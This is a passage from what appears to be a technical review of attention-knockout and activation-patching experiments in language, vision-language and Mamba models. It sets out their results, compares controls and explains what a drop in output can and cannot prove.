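Up to layer 12, copying clean marker states hardly helps, because information from the swapped names still reaches the markers in later layers. Copying clean name states helps only until the markers have received the information from the names. Both curves change most at layer 16, where cutting a single layer also had its largest effect, lowering the shortcut rate by 41.2 points. On the other two sets of options, about hardware failures and sentiment, restoration from the marker states rose a little later and was 0.70 at layer 16. Copying the descriptions, the question or the text restored at most 0.05 at any layer.

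At layer 16, the values for markers and names sum to 1.46, so the contributions are not additive, unlike in the invented case. Either clean markers or clean names alone can restore much of the decision. The layers in this range probably deliver overlapping information, which would also explain why no single-layer cut matched the effect of cutting four layers.

Patching showed that clean marker states are enough to restore the decision from layer 16 on, which cutting edges could not have shown. But patching couldn't rule out that the markers had received the names through the descriptions. The knockouts ruled that out, and they also showed that the markers' attention in the early layers hardly matters for the shortcut.

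Switching off whole heads was much less precise than the four-layer cut. On the questions about hardware failures and sentiment, averaging out the 80 most influential heads reduced the shortcut from 75.0 to 29.4 percent, but accuracy with the original names on the full sample fell to 41.9 percent. The four-layer cut reduced the shortcut on the same questions to 19.4 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

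### A suppressed route

The researchers also trained versions of Laya on questions with randomised names, some of which they had moved onto the wrong descriptions. One of these versions followed the name in 11.2 percent of the 320 questions. When the researchers blocked its markers from attending to their own descriptions in layers 14 to 17, this shortcut rate rose to 55.9 percent. In a second version, whose training covered only two of the four sets of options, the same block raised the rate from 15.9 to 58.1 percent. Training had apparently strengthened the description route and left the name route in place.

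Another explanation is that the markers start reading the names only when the descriptions are unavailable. Even with the descriptions in place, blocking the first version's name edges in layers 14 to 17 lowered its shortcut rate from 11.2 to 4.7 percent, so the names still had some influence. When the researchers deleted the descriptions from the input, this version answered 83.0 percent of all questions correctly, but only 24.8 percent when they also blocked these name edges. The route through the middle layers evidently still exists, although its influence is normally small.

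Renormalization could also have increased the markers' attention to the names when the description edges were cut. In the ordinary fine-tuned version, the markers give their own descriptions only 3.7 percent of their attention on average, so the increase would be very small in most heads. A few heads attend much more to descriptions, and value zeroing would test whether the increase in those heads matters.

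Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down predictions, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. They expected the markers to attend to names in the first third of the network, but blocking this attention within layers 0 to 7 lowered the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. They also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the summed head effects, but the share was 29 percent. They correctly predicted the depth at which patching would restore the decision. No outside party time-stamped the predictions, but so many misses make it less likely that the researchers' expectations shaped the findings.

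The evidence is limited to one architecture and four short, familiar sets of options. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, although a second model agreed with 94 to 99 percent of the labels. The inputs averaged only 101 tokens. Two thirds of Laya's layers attend to at most 64 tokens on either side, so information may take a different route in longer texts.

### Attention weight and causal effect

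*Deneb-Vritra* also compares attention mass with causal effect. Across 13 four-layer windows, the markers' attention to their own names correlated at 0.73 with the drop from cutting those edges. The windows overlap, so there are fewer than 13 independent measurements. Across the 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and its effect was 0.01.

We can't yet conclude that attention fails to identify the important heads, because the head-level test replaced each head's whole output with an average, while the window-level test cut only the name edges. One head in layer 15 gives 0.0 percent of its attention to the names, yet replacing its output reduced the lead of the option with the right name by 3.70. Replacing the output of a layer 16 head that gives the names 71.8 percent reduced the lead by nearly the same amount, 3.81. The layer 15 head must contribute by some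 means other than attending to the names, and cutting its name edges would change almost nothing. Cutting the name edges one head at a time would be a better test of whether attention predicts their importance.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, replacing image values in the 32 letter-reading heads, which were chosen by their effect, changed the answer as intended in 93.7 percent of cases. The figure was 50.0 percent for 100 heads that earlier work had chosen by attention. The two groups share 23 heads. Some of the difference may come from the task, because the earlier work chose its heads using descriptions of comic panels.

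A third case suggests a larger role for attention. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Ending the prompt with an empty four-token reasoning block turns reasoning off. Reinforcement learning in this mode raised the 8B model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 17 to 43 percent. Zhu and colleagues suspected that much of the gain came from reactivating the reasoning mode.

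The first experiment blocked the response tokens in the original models from attending to the empty block and measured how far the hidden states moved on a scale from 0 (the mode without reasoning) to 1 (the reasoning mode).

| Heads in which they cut attention to the block | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
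| A random 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Attention is a good guide here, probably because it is concentrated in a small share of heads. About 90 percent of heads give the block less than 1 percent of their attention, so the random cuts removed very little attention.

Zhu and colleagues then patched between models. They ran the original model on a fixed response and replaced one head's output with the same head's output from the trained model. In Qwen3-8B, patching a single head produced 44 percent of the shift that training had caused. In each of the three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5 percent of heads that attend most to the empty block.

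The two methods therefore identify the same heads, but the patch copies each head's entire output, including the effects of changes that began in earlier layers of the trained model, so it doesn't establish that training changed how the heads read the empty block. To test this, one could replace only the part of each head's output that comes from the block's four tokens.

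## What a change in the output proves

Suppose a cut lowers the probability of the right answer by 60 percent. To draw a conclusion about the model from this drop, an experimenter needs three premises:

1. The mask removed the chosen edges and no others.
2. Nothing else of consequence changed.
3. The output got worse.

Together, the three premises support the conclusion that the edges carried information the model needed. Checks on the code can establish the first premise, and measurement can establish the third, although it needs care when accuracy is close to chance. The second premise, that the cut changes nothing else, is the weakest. Taken literally, it is always false, because every cut rescales the remaining attention weights and can change the reading position's state in all later layers. The experimenter has to show that these side effects do not explain the drop in accuracy.

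### States the model never meets

During training, each position could attend to every position that the model's ordinary mask allows, and later layers learned to work with the resulting states. Blocking some of this attention can produce states unlike any that occurred in training. Later layers may then process them badly for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push hidden states outside the range a model naturally produces. This is harmless if later computation ignores the directions in which the state has moved. It is "pernicious" if the new state activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two cases are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody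 knows independently which interventions work for the right reason. These papers deal mainly with interventions that replace or edit states, but a mask raises the same problem. It can damage the output or open a pathway that hides a real loss.

One sign of damage is a second cut that undoes the effect of the first. Shi and colleagues tested two cuts in the robot model π0.5, separately and together. One blocked attention between the image and the text, in both directions, during prefill. The other blocked attention from the action positions to the text during generation. The table gives success rates over 200 attempts per set of tasks.

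| Cut | Long tasks (%) | Goal tasks (%) | Spatial tasks (%) | Object tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Between image and text, prefill | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| From text to actions, generation | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Both | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

On the long tasks, the prefill cut reduced success to zero, but adding the second cut brought it back to 71.5 percent. Removing more edges can't supply missing information, so the first cut must have left enough information for 71.5 percent success. Perhaps the text states, formed without access to the image, disrupted the action positions until the second cut blocked them. The other three sets of tasks don't show this recovery, so the prefill cut may have removed information needed there.

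The text cut is also hard to interpret. It lowered success by about 14 points on average over the four sets, almost entirely because of the long tasks. Blocking only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from blocking the formatting tokens, one of which is the marker that acts as an attention sink, rather than from losing the instruction.

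When a model gives several answers in a row, a cut that alters the first answer also changes the text the model reads when it gives the second. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) studies vision-language models that answer several questions about one image in a single response. It avoids this problem by fixing the earlier answers to those from the run without a cut.

### From no change to no use

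A model may use a set of edges even if cutting them leaves the output unchanged, as research on how images influence answers in vision-language models shows.

These models turn an image into a series of tokens, which usually come before the question. Visual information can go from the image to the last position directly or through the question. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* tests both routes in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a 40-layer model, with six types of question about photographs. The researchers used nine-layer windows and questions that the model nearly always answered correctly.

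| Cut | Change in the answer's probability | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| From image to question | about −60% on average | 0 to 4 |
| From image to question | about −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two | around 10 |
| From question to last position | up to about −30% on questions that offer two attributes | middle |
| From image to last position | negligible for most question types | none |
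| From last position to itself | negligible | none |

The researchers then sorted the image patches by whether they contained the objects mentioned in the question. Blocking the question tokens from attending to patches without these objects caused most of the first drop, and blocking them from attending to patches with the objects caused most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first gather general information about the whole image and then details of the relevant objects, and that the last position gets its visual information from the question tokens.

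The first stage is less certain than the second. The patches without relevant objects may outnumber the others, in which case blocking them removes more edges. Damage in the earliest layers can also affect every later layer. Blocking an equal number of randomly chosen patches in the same layers would test both explanations.

The claim that the image contributes little directly to the last position is based on a knockout that had no effect. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with activation patching as well as knockout. They paired images that called for different answers to the same question. While the model processed one image, they replaced the states at the text positions in every layer with those from the run on the other image. If the answer still matched the first image, the last position must have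 taken the visual information directly from the image tokens.

The table compares these results with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from cutting each route in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. "Localization" means saying where in the image an object is, and "relations" means saying where it is relative to another object.

| Task | Answers that match the image despite patched text (%) | Cut from image to last position | Cut from image to text | Cut from text to last position |
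|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, synthetic | 2.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localization, synthetic | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 96.7 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, photographs | 8.6 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, photographs | 10.1 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

For recognition, the patching results show that the model normally takes the object's identity directly from the image tokens. But cutting the edges it uses to do this in every layer does not impair recognition, so the text positions evidently hold a second copy of the identity. To confirm this, Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise but inserted the text states from the run with the real image. The model still named the object for every synthetic image and for 81.9 percent of the photographs.

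Patching the text had almost no effect on recognition while the image was intact, so the second copy normally has little influence on the answer. It becomes important when the experimenter blocks the direct route. Knockout alone would have given the wrong impression of how the model recognizes objects.

Blocking attention from the last position to the text has little effect even on relations, where patching shows that the model depends on the text. Salazar and colleagues left the prompt's special tokens open, so visual information could have reached the last position through them. The last position might also have switched to attending to the image directly. Blocking the special tokens too, and then the image as well, would help decide between these explanations.

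Accuracy may miss part of the effect. The model answered every synthetic question correctly, so a cut could have lowered the correct answer's probability considerably without changing the top answer. The earlier LLaVA experiments measured probabilities, so they are more sensitive to such a drop.

Prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement about the direct route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, recognition shifted towards the text route. Three of the six question types in the LLaVA study also offer two options, such as "wood or metal". Vision-language models don't seem to always use the same route.

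A backup head creates a similar problem, but it contributes more only after another head has lost its input, whereas the second copy exists before the cut. Salazar and colleagues point out that backup circuits in text-only models usually compensate only partly, while the switch between routes in their experiments maintained nearly full performance.

Testing on less familiar data can reveal a dependence that doesn't show up on familiar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), making attention uniform reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average for data like the training data, but had substantial effects on a different kind of data. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. They consider a negative ablation result weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

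The time of the cut matters too, because the answer positions may need the image only until the relevant details have reached the text. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) therefore varies both the layer and the generated token from which the answer positions lose access to the image. A separate cut blocks the current question from attending to the image.

### Controls for general damage

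Controls test whether a drop is specific to the chosen edges. The simplest control blocks the same position from attending to a random span with as many tokens as the original source. If the drop is just as large, the original drop is little evidence about that source in particular. If there is no drop, the number of blocked edges alone can't explain the original one.

A random span of equal size may receive much less attention than the source, as in the image-generator experiments, so a better control removes a similar attention mass. Exact matching is difficult because a span that matches the source in one head may not match it in another.

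Kadir and Sonntag (2026) deal with this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* by comparing groups of heads instead of spans. They took groups of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that put much of their attention on the relevant part of an image, and blocked them from attending to the image at all. The model then chose which of four objects a photograph showed. In the most affected case, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.126 more than it did with an unrelated photograph.

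The two groups of heads with the largest effects were also compared with 250 random groups that had the same number of heads in each layer. The chosen groups' effects were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. The effects remained when the random heads were also matched on attention to the image, so the amount of attention to the image doesn't explain them.

The number of random draws matters because it limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random groups do at least as much harm as the chosen one, the p-value is

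$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

Even if no random group does as much harm as the chosen group, $p$ cannot fall below 0.5 with one draw, 0.048 with 20 draws or 0.004 with 250. Kadir and Sonntag found that two earlier studies of visual heads had each used a single draw. In their own test, which redirected attention rather than blocking it, the scores of individual random groups from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a single draw could have made almost any group look special or useless.

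The control task must also leave room for performance to fall. With an unrelated photograph, the model has no visual evidence for any of the four options, so even a badly damaged model may do no worse than before. Kadir and Sonntag found that the cut hardly changed the result in this condition, but this is little evidence about damage. They also used a control question that the model could answer from the text. Blocking attention to the text in groups of heads chosen to cause general damage lowered the right answer's probability by 0.23 to 0.78, so this control could show a loss. When they blocked attention to the image in those groups instead, the loss on the photograph exceeded the loss on the text question by at most 0.010, compared with 0.112 for the visual heads.

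Another option is to keep the layers the same and change the source or the reader. In *Deneb-Vritra*, blocking the markers' attention to their own names in four middle layers weakened the name shortcut. Blocking their attention to the question, the text or the other options had no such effect. The drop therefore probably didn't come from disrupting attention in those layers generally, although these sources may not receive the same attention mass.

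*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that mention a cultural item and then name two identities, only one of which is associated with the item. The main knockout blocks the associated identity from attending to the item in particular heads. One control blocks the other identity instead, in the same heads, and a second repeats the main knockout in random heads. Comparing the main knockout with these controls tests whether its effect depends on which identity is blocked and in which heads.

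A control knockout that has no effect is informative only if it removes attention edges the model had. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocks text tokens from attending to video tokens and, as a control, blocks video tokens from attending to text. A causal mask already prevents video tokens from attending to text that follows them, so the control removes only edges to text that comes before the video.

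### Two cuts with opposite effects

A double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single control. It uses two cuts and two conditions, and each cut does harm in a different condition but not in the other. If one condition were more fragile, both cuts should do more harm there.

Abhinandan and colleagues obtained this pattern by moving the question. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 pairs of an image and a yes/no question, with the question either before or after the image. In all 36 layers, they blocked the last position, where the model answers, from attending to the question, the image or a random span of text.

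| Cut from the last position | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a cut | 0.576 | 0.588 |
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text span | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The model depends on direct access to whichever comes last, the question or the image, but not to the one that comes first. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the losses from cutting that access are 0.020 to 0.096 for the question and 0.040 to 0.152 for the image. For each cut, the difference between the two orders is also statistically significant. This comparison is needed because a significant result and a nonsignificant result may not differ significantly from each other.

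These losses are large relative to the model's small margin above chance. Chance is about 0.5, since the benchmark balances its yes/no answers and a model that collapsed to a constant "Yes" scored 0.503 on the full set. With the question last, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532, losing nearly two thirds of its margin above chance. With the question first, it fell from 0.576 to 0.480, which is indistinguishable from chance with 250 pairs. The direct edges to the image therefore account for all the measurable success in that condition.

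The low starting accuracy also limits how far the result generalizes. On the full benchmark, the same model scored 0.753 with the question first and 0.792 with it last. Sampling error can't explain a gap of about 0.2, so the 250 pairs must differ from the full benchmark in difficulty or some other way. The model may use these edges differently on questions it can answer reliably.

The random span is a good control for the question but a poor one for the image. In a sample of prompts from this benchmark, the image averaged 2,305 tokens and all the text together only 65, so no span of text could match the image in size. The same image cut had no effect when the question came last, so the size of the cut alone can't explain the loss. But the last position also attended less to the image in that order. In a separate set of 150 questions, the share of its attention that went to the image peaked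 at 0.094 with the question last and 0.237 with the question first.

The question shows the same tendency, with a peak of 0.148 when it came last and 0.068 when it came first. In both orders, the harmful cut removed the source next to the answer, and that source received more attention there than it did in the other order. The double dissociation rules out a general effect of cutting the question or the image. It doesn't completely rule out damage from losing a large share of nearby attention, so a control with equal attention mass would still be useful.

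A broader cut gives a clearer sign of damage. With the question first, Abhinandan and colleagues also blocked all positions after the question from attending to the image, and accuracy fell by 0.204. From a starting point of 0.576, this would leave 0.372, but a model that merely lacks the image should get about half of these balanced questions right. The drop below half needs another explanation, such as misleading states or answers that are neither "Yes" nor "No". Abhinandan and colleagues say the broader cut behaves less cleanly and treat it only as supporting evidence.

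### Cuts that repair wrong answers

General damage is a poor explanation when a cut makes a model more accurate. *Back to the Question*, for example, used cuts to repair answers that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong when five irrelevant images were added. It tested 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without the irrelevant images, and 4,118 that it answered correctly both with and without them. The table compares the cuts into the text and into the images with a broader cut and a narrower one, all in layers 9 to 17.

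| Cut | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant images to all other positions | 56 | 5 |
| From irrelevant images to all later text | 47 | 5 |
| From irrelevant images to the answer position only | 3 | 2 |
| From everything before each image to that image | 10 | 57 |

Lucky guesses can't explain the repairs in the second row. The researchers repeated each multiple-choice question with the options rotated, so that the right answer appeared once in every position, and required the model to be right every time. A damaged model that always chose the same letter would fail every question. Random guessing would pass only 1 in 256 questions with four options, and 1 in 4 with two.

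Some of the wrong answers were probably borderline, and almost any disturbance might have corrected them. Other knockouts give a rough idea of how often this happens. Blocking the later text from the irrelevant images in layers 18 to 27 repaired only 7 percent of the wrong answers, and blocking only the answer position repaired at most 4 percent in any range of layers. Most of the 47 percent therefore seems to come specifically from blocking the text's access to the irrelevant images in the middle layers.

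The small effect at the answer position also implies that information from the irrelevant images does most of its harm through other text tokens. The answer position's attention to the question peaks at layer 14, where it could pick up the misleading information.

The cut could also help by strengthening the text's attention to the relevant image. This effect is probably small, because the question tokens give only about 10 to 15 percent of their attention to all the images together. Removing all of that attention would multiply the other weights by less than 1.2 on average, although the factor could be much larger in a few heads. Setting the irrelevant images' values to zero for the text positions would test this explanation without increasing the other weights.

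Repairs have to be weighed against damage. On BLINK, one of the five benchmarks, the cut into the images repaired 53 percent of the wrong answers (about 47 questions) but damaged 46 percent of the right ones (about 103). The text cut repaired 49 percent of the wrong answers (about 44) and damaged 5 percent of the right ones (about 11).

The image cut is also an imperfect comparison. It stops each image from attending to anything before it, including the opening tokens of the prompt and the attention sink at the first position. Some of the 57 percent damage could come from losing the sink rather than from blocking attention between the images. Repeating the cut while letting the images attend to the opening tokens would separate the two effects.

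## State-space models and long generated texts

Attention knockout removes entries from a matrix of attention weights. Mamba, a family of language models from 2023, has no such matrix because it stores information about earlier tokens in a state that it updates as it reads. Long generated texts are a separate problem because each new token adds connections between token positions, and removing a connection can change which tokens the model writes next.

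### An implied weight between two positions

A Mamba layer processes many channels separately. In each channel, a small state $z$ summarizes the text up to the current position. At position $t$, the layer shrinks the old state, adds the new input $c_t$ and computes an output $s_t$:

$$z_t=\bar A_t z_{t-1}+\bar B_t c_t,\qquad s_t=\bar C_t z_t.$$

The three factors depend on the input at $t$, so some tokens persist in the state and others fade quickly. Nothing in these equations links a reading position $q$ to a single source $k$. But once the factors are known, the update is linear, and repeated substitution gives

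$$s_q=\sum_{k\le q} w_{qk}\,c_k,\qquad w_{qk}=\bar C_q\Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q}\bar A_i\Big)\bar B_k.$$

The number $w_{qk}$ is an implied attention weight. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) introduced this view, which gives each channel its own attention matrix. $\bar C_q$ acts roughly as a query and $\bar B_k$ as a key, while the product measures how much of the source remains after the tokens in between.

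Suppose $\bar A$ is 0.5 at every position, $\bar B$ and $\bar C$ are 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. The state is then 4, 4 and 3. At the third position, the implied weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so each token contributes 1 to the output of 3. Cutting the edge from the first token lowers the output to 2 and leaves the other two contributions unchanged, because there is no softmax to renormalize the weights. The running state stays the same, so later positions can still receive information from the first token.

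### How the convolution gets round a cut

Before the state update, a short convolution mixes each position with the three before it to produce the input $c_k$. The value $a_k$ that position $k$ feeds into the convolution therefore enters $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$ as well as $c_k$.

In "Beats Music is owned by", with one token per word, information from "Music" therefore also enters the convolved inputs at "is", "owned" and "by". Setting the implied weight from "Music" to "by" to zero removes only the information that reaches "by" through the input at "Music". The other three inputs, including the one at "by" itself, still contain information from "Music".

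Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, considered subtracting these parts too, but a nonlinear function, SiLU, follows the convolution, so the output doesn't split into a share for each token. For example, SiLU turns 1 into 0.73 and 2 into 1.76, which add up to 2.49, but it turns 3 into 2.86. When they subtracted only the term for one edge, Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from the source, both when copying text and when recalling facts.

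### Blocking a token from everything after it

Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore stopped trying to block single edges and instead replaced $a_k$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops the source from passing its information to any later position in that layer. They did this in windows of 10 layers, out of the model's 64, for 700 facts from six relations, and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

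- **Tokens outside the subject:** the probability fell by up to 50 percent, in the early-middle layers.
- **All subject tokens:** it fell in the early layers and again at layers 43 to 48.
- **Last subject token only:** it fell around layers 20 and 21. From layer 30 on, the curve followed the one for the whole subject, with a weaker effect.

The early drop for the subject is unsurprising, because the block also stops the last subject token from combining the tokens of the name. The later drop resembles the extraction step that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. Activation patching supports this reading and locates the transfer at about the same depth. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched states for 400 facts into runs with a different subject. Patching the last subject token had a strong effect up to layer 46 and almost none afterwards, while the effect of patching the last position of the prompt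 jumped to its maximum after layer 46.

Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this cut can't show that the last position took the information directly from the subject. The same limitation applies to any cut that isolates a source.

### Cutting single edges in Mamba

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, went back to cutting single edges by setting the implied attention weight to zero. For Mamba-2, they used a known equivalence between its state-space layer and a form of attention without a softmax. The usual code never computes the attention matrix, so they rewrote the layer to construct it. They tested 672 CounterFact prompts that all the main models completed correctly, cutting only edges into the last position, in windows of nine layers.

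| Edges cut into the last position | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers |
| From the relation | Late layers: a drop, then a sharp rise | Late layers: a drop, then a sharp rise | GPT-2: large drop in early layers, fading later |
| From the last position itself | Late layers: a drop, then a sharp rise | No strong dependence | Little effect |
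| From the first token | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect in nearly all models |

The result for subject tokens is the most consistent. It held in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and in Mamba models of several sizes. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were at roughly 70 percent of the depth, about the same relative depth as layers 43 to 48 in the earlier study.

The missing first-token effect also makes sense. Mamba's implied weights don't have to sum to one, so its channels need no sink.

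Sen Sharma and colleagues found that Mamba depends on the relation tokens in early-middle layers, whereas Endy and colleagues found a strong dependence only in later layers. The difference may arise because the two studies blocked different paths. Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked information flow from the relation tokens to all later positions. Endy and colleagues blocked it only to the last position, so the information could still get there through the positions in between.

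The convolution could explain more of the difference. Relation words often come just before the last position, and the convolution mixes them into it without using the implied weights. Endy and colleagues say their method can't explain the role of the convolution, so the lack of an early relation effect in their experiment is weak evidence that Mamba doesn't use the relation there.

For the same reason, cutting the last position off from itself also removes what the convolution has gathered from its neighbours. Some of Mamba-1's apparent dependence on the last position may therefore be a dependence on the words just before it. Mamba-2 also has a short convolution but doesn't show this dependence, so the convolution alone can't explain it.

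The strangest result is that cutting the last position off from itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this. A cut can't add knowledge, but the model already ranked the right answer first on every prompt in the sample. If the cut only sharpens the output distribution, the probabilities of all these answers would approach 1. Repeating the cut on prompts that the model gets wrong would test this, because sharpening should raise the probabilities of its wrong answers just as much.

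Mamba also lets researchers cut edges in selected channels. Endy and colleagues sorted the channels by how slowly their state decays. Cutting the subject edges only in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third had little effect. The formula for $w_{qk}$ predicts much of this. If a state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step, only a thousandth of the source is left after three steps, so a fast channel carries almost no information from the subject unless the subject is very close.

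### Recorded text and live generation

The number of edges grows with the square of the text's length. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Their texts averaged 4,208 tokens, which gives nearly 9 million edges per head and about 17 billion across their model's 1,920 heads. They grouped the tokens into about 144 sentences per text, which leaves roughly 10,000 sentence pairs to examine.

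An experimenter can apply a cut to such a text after it is finished or while the model is generating it. In the first case, the experimenter feeds the finished text back into the model with some edges blocked and compares the predicted probabilities at each position with the original ones. The text stays the same, so any difference comes from the cut. In the second case, the model samples its next token under the cut and then continues from whatever it wrote.

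Small changes accumulate as a model generates text. If a cut has a 0.1 percent chance of changing each sampled token, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 tokens differs. After that, the runs with and without the cut contain different text, and later differences may come from the changed text rather than directly from the cut. Sampling also produces different texts without any cut, so the experimenter needs many runs of each kind.

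Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning during live generation also gives the model many chances to correct its errors. They switched off whole attention heads while their model solved 32 mathematics problems. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, and removing 256 randomly chosen ones lowered accuracy only from 64.1 to 52.7 percent.

Recorded text is better for measuring how much an edge contributes, while live generation is better for testing whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Zhu and colleagues knocked out the empty reasoning block in Qwen3 models using recorded responses, which let them compare the cut with deleting the block from the prompt. In the 8B model, the cut closed 89 percent of the gap between the two modes' predictions and deletion closed 93 percent, so masking a four-token block evidently has nearly the same effect as removing it.

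These percentages leave out the first token of the response, because the model predicts it at the last position of the block, which the cut doesn't affect. The two modes' predictions diverge by 17 to 20 nats (a unit of difference between distributions) at that token, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 per token afterwards. Recorded text continues with the same first token whatever the model predicts, but in live generation a different first token could change the whole response.

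Zhu and colleagues therefore had to test claims about accuracy in live runs, using activation patching. While the trained 8B model wrote its answers, they replaced an eight-dimensional part of its hidden states with the original model's values for the same tokens. This lowered accuracy from 41.1 to 24.4 percent, removing 75 percent of the gain from training.

### Blocking one sentence of reasoning

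Bogdan and colleagues studied which earlier sentences each sentence in a chain of thought depends on. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Their data were 20 recorded solutions, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems.

For each sentence $i$, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. At each later token $t$, they calculated the KL divergence $D_t^{(i)}$ between the model's predictions with and without the block. The effect on a later sentence $j$ with $n_j$ tokens is the average logarithm:

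$$E_{i\to j}=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t\in j}\log D_t^{(i)}.$$

One run with sentence $i$ blocked gives its effect on all later sentences, so a text with 144 sentences needs about 144 runs.

Averaging logarithms gives more weight to small changes at many tokens than to a large change at one. Suppose the divergence is 1 at one token of a ten-token sentence and 0.001 at the other nine. The plain average is 0.1, but averaging the logarithms gives a geometric mean of about 0.002. A sentence with 0.01 at every token would rank higher, although its plain average is ten times smaller. A sentence that depends on an earlier one for a single number can therefore rank too low.

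Bogdan and colleagues describe the result as the direct effect of one sentence on another. It is direct in that the words in between can't change, but their hidden states do, because those sentences also lose access to sentence $i$. The measure therefore includes information that would have reached sentence $j$ through relay tokens. Blocking access to sentence $i$ only for sentence $j$ would exclude these routes, but it would require a separate run for each pair.

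They checked the method against resampling, which doesn't block attention. The model continued the text 100 times with sentence $i$ in place and 100 times from just before it, writing a replacement for sentence $i$ each time. They compared how often a sentence with the same meaning as sentence $j$ appeared in the two sets, counting only replacements that differed in meaning from sentence $i$. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 texts, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). The average was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

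Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure different things. The correlations show that the cut captures something real, but 0.20 is too low to trust any individual link. Some of the correlation could also come from distance alone, if both measures are higher for sentences that are close together.

In one example, the model has to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 19 bits, notices the discrepancy and looks for the reason, which is that the leading digit needs only three bits. Blocking the sentence where the model decides to check the 20-bit answer markedly affected the later sentence that states the 19-bit result, and the one where it suggests leading zeros as the explanation.

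Resampling identified a different sentence as important, the proposal to convert the number to decimal. Accuracy rose sharply once the model had written it. None of the strongest knockout links that Bogdan and colleagues list starts at that sentence, probably because the knockout uses recorded text. The proposal matters because it leads the model to do the conversion, but the recording includes the conversion even when attention to the proposal is blocked, and the model can continue it from the numbers already written.

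### A cheaper approximation

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also works on recorded text. Its main method, AttriCoT, deletes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the recorded words of each later passage become. Unlike the KL divergence, this measure uses only the probabilities of the words the model wrote, so it doesn't change if two alternatives swap probabilities while the recorded word's probability stays the same.

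The researchers also tried a shortcut based on attention. After one ordinary run, they removed a single layer's attention weights on a passage, renormalized the rest and recalculated the attention output. They then sent the result through that layer's MLP and on to the prediction head, skipping all later layers.

This avoids a full run for each passage, but it is an approximation even within the part of the model it covers. Removing a passage would change the hidden states of later passages, and therefore their keys and values. The shortcut keeps the old keys and values, which still contain any information that came from the removed passage. The researchers call the neglected changes "second-order effects", but these include all effects that pass through relay tokens, and those may not be small.

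To compare methods, they removed the passages that each method ranked highest, up to 20 percent of the preceding text, and measured how far the probability of the recorded words fell. These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where higher is better:

| Method | DeepSeek Llama-8B | DeepSeek Qwen-14B | DeepSeek Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT (deletion) | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
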